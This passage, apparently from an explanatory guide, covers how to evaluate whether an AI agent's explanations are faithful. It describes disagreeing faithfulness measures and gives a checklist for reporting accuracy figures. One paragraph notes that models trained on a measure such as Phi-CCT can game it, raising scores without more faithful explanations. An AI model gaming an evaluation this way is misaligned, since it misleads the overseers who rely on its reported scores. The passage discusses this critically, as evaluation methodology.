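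Agreement with a second measure is reassuring, but disagreement is harder to interpret. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), different tests of faithfulness rely on different assumptions, and their conclusions vary between tasks and models. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proves that measures can even rank explanations differently. The paper offers a practical way to locate a disagreement by comparing which comparisons each measure makes, how it assesses them, and how it combines the results. For example, if the shop's reruns change the date and tone, and a second test changes only the date, the two may disagree because the second doesn't test tone.

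A measure becomes less trustworthy once somebody trains the agent to do well on it. Cheah and colleagues rewarded models for almost exactly what Phi-CCT measures, so a higher Phi-CCT afterward was partly guaranteed, and their checks for copying and shorter explanations covered only two ways to game it. The Luxembourg researchers took a better approach. One of their methods repeatedly rewrote an explanation to raise a language model's score for it, with extra points for fluency, but human experts scored the results. On the landing task, GPT-4o's average soundness rose from 1.05 to 1.84 out of 2, which is more convincing than the same gain in scores from the language model that guided the rewriting.

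### What a report of "90%" must state

- The test: what counted as accurate, and whether graders saw only the text or also the policy, the records and the reruns.
- The unit and the count, such as 180 of 200 decisions, along with any cases left out.
- How the shop chose the cases, with separate results for refusals and disputed cases.
- The interval.
- Who or what graded the explanations, how well the graders agreed after correcting for chance, and the score before and after correcting for a judge model's errors.
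- What shuffled explanations and planted false ones scored on the same test.
- How much the figure changed between runs.
- Whether anyone had trained or tuned the agent on this measure.
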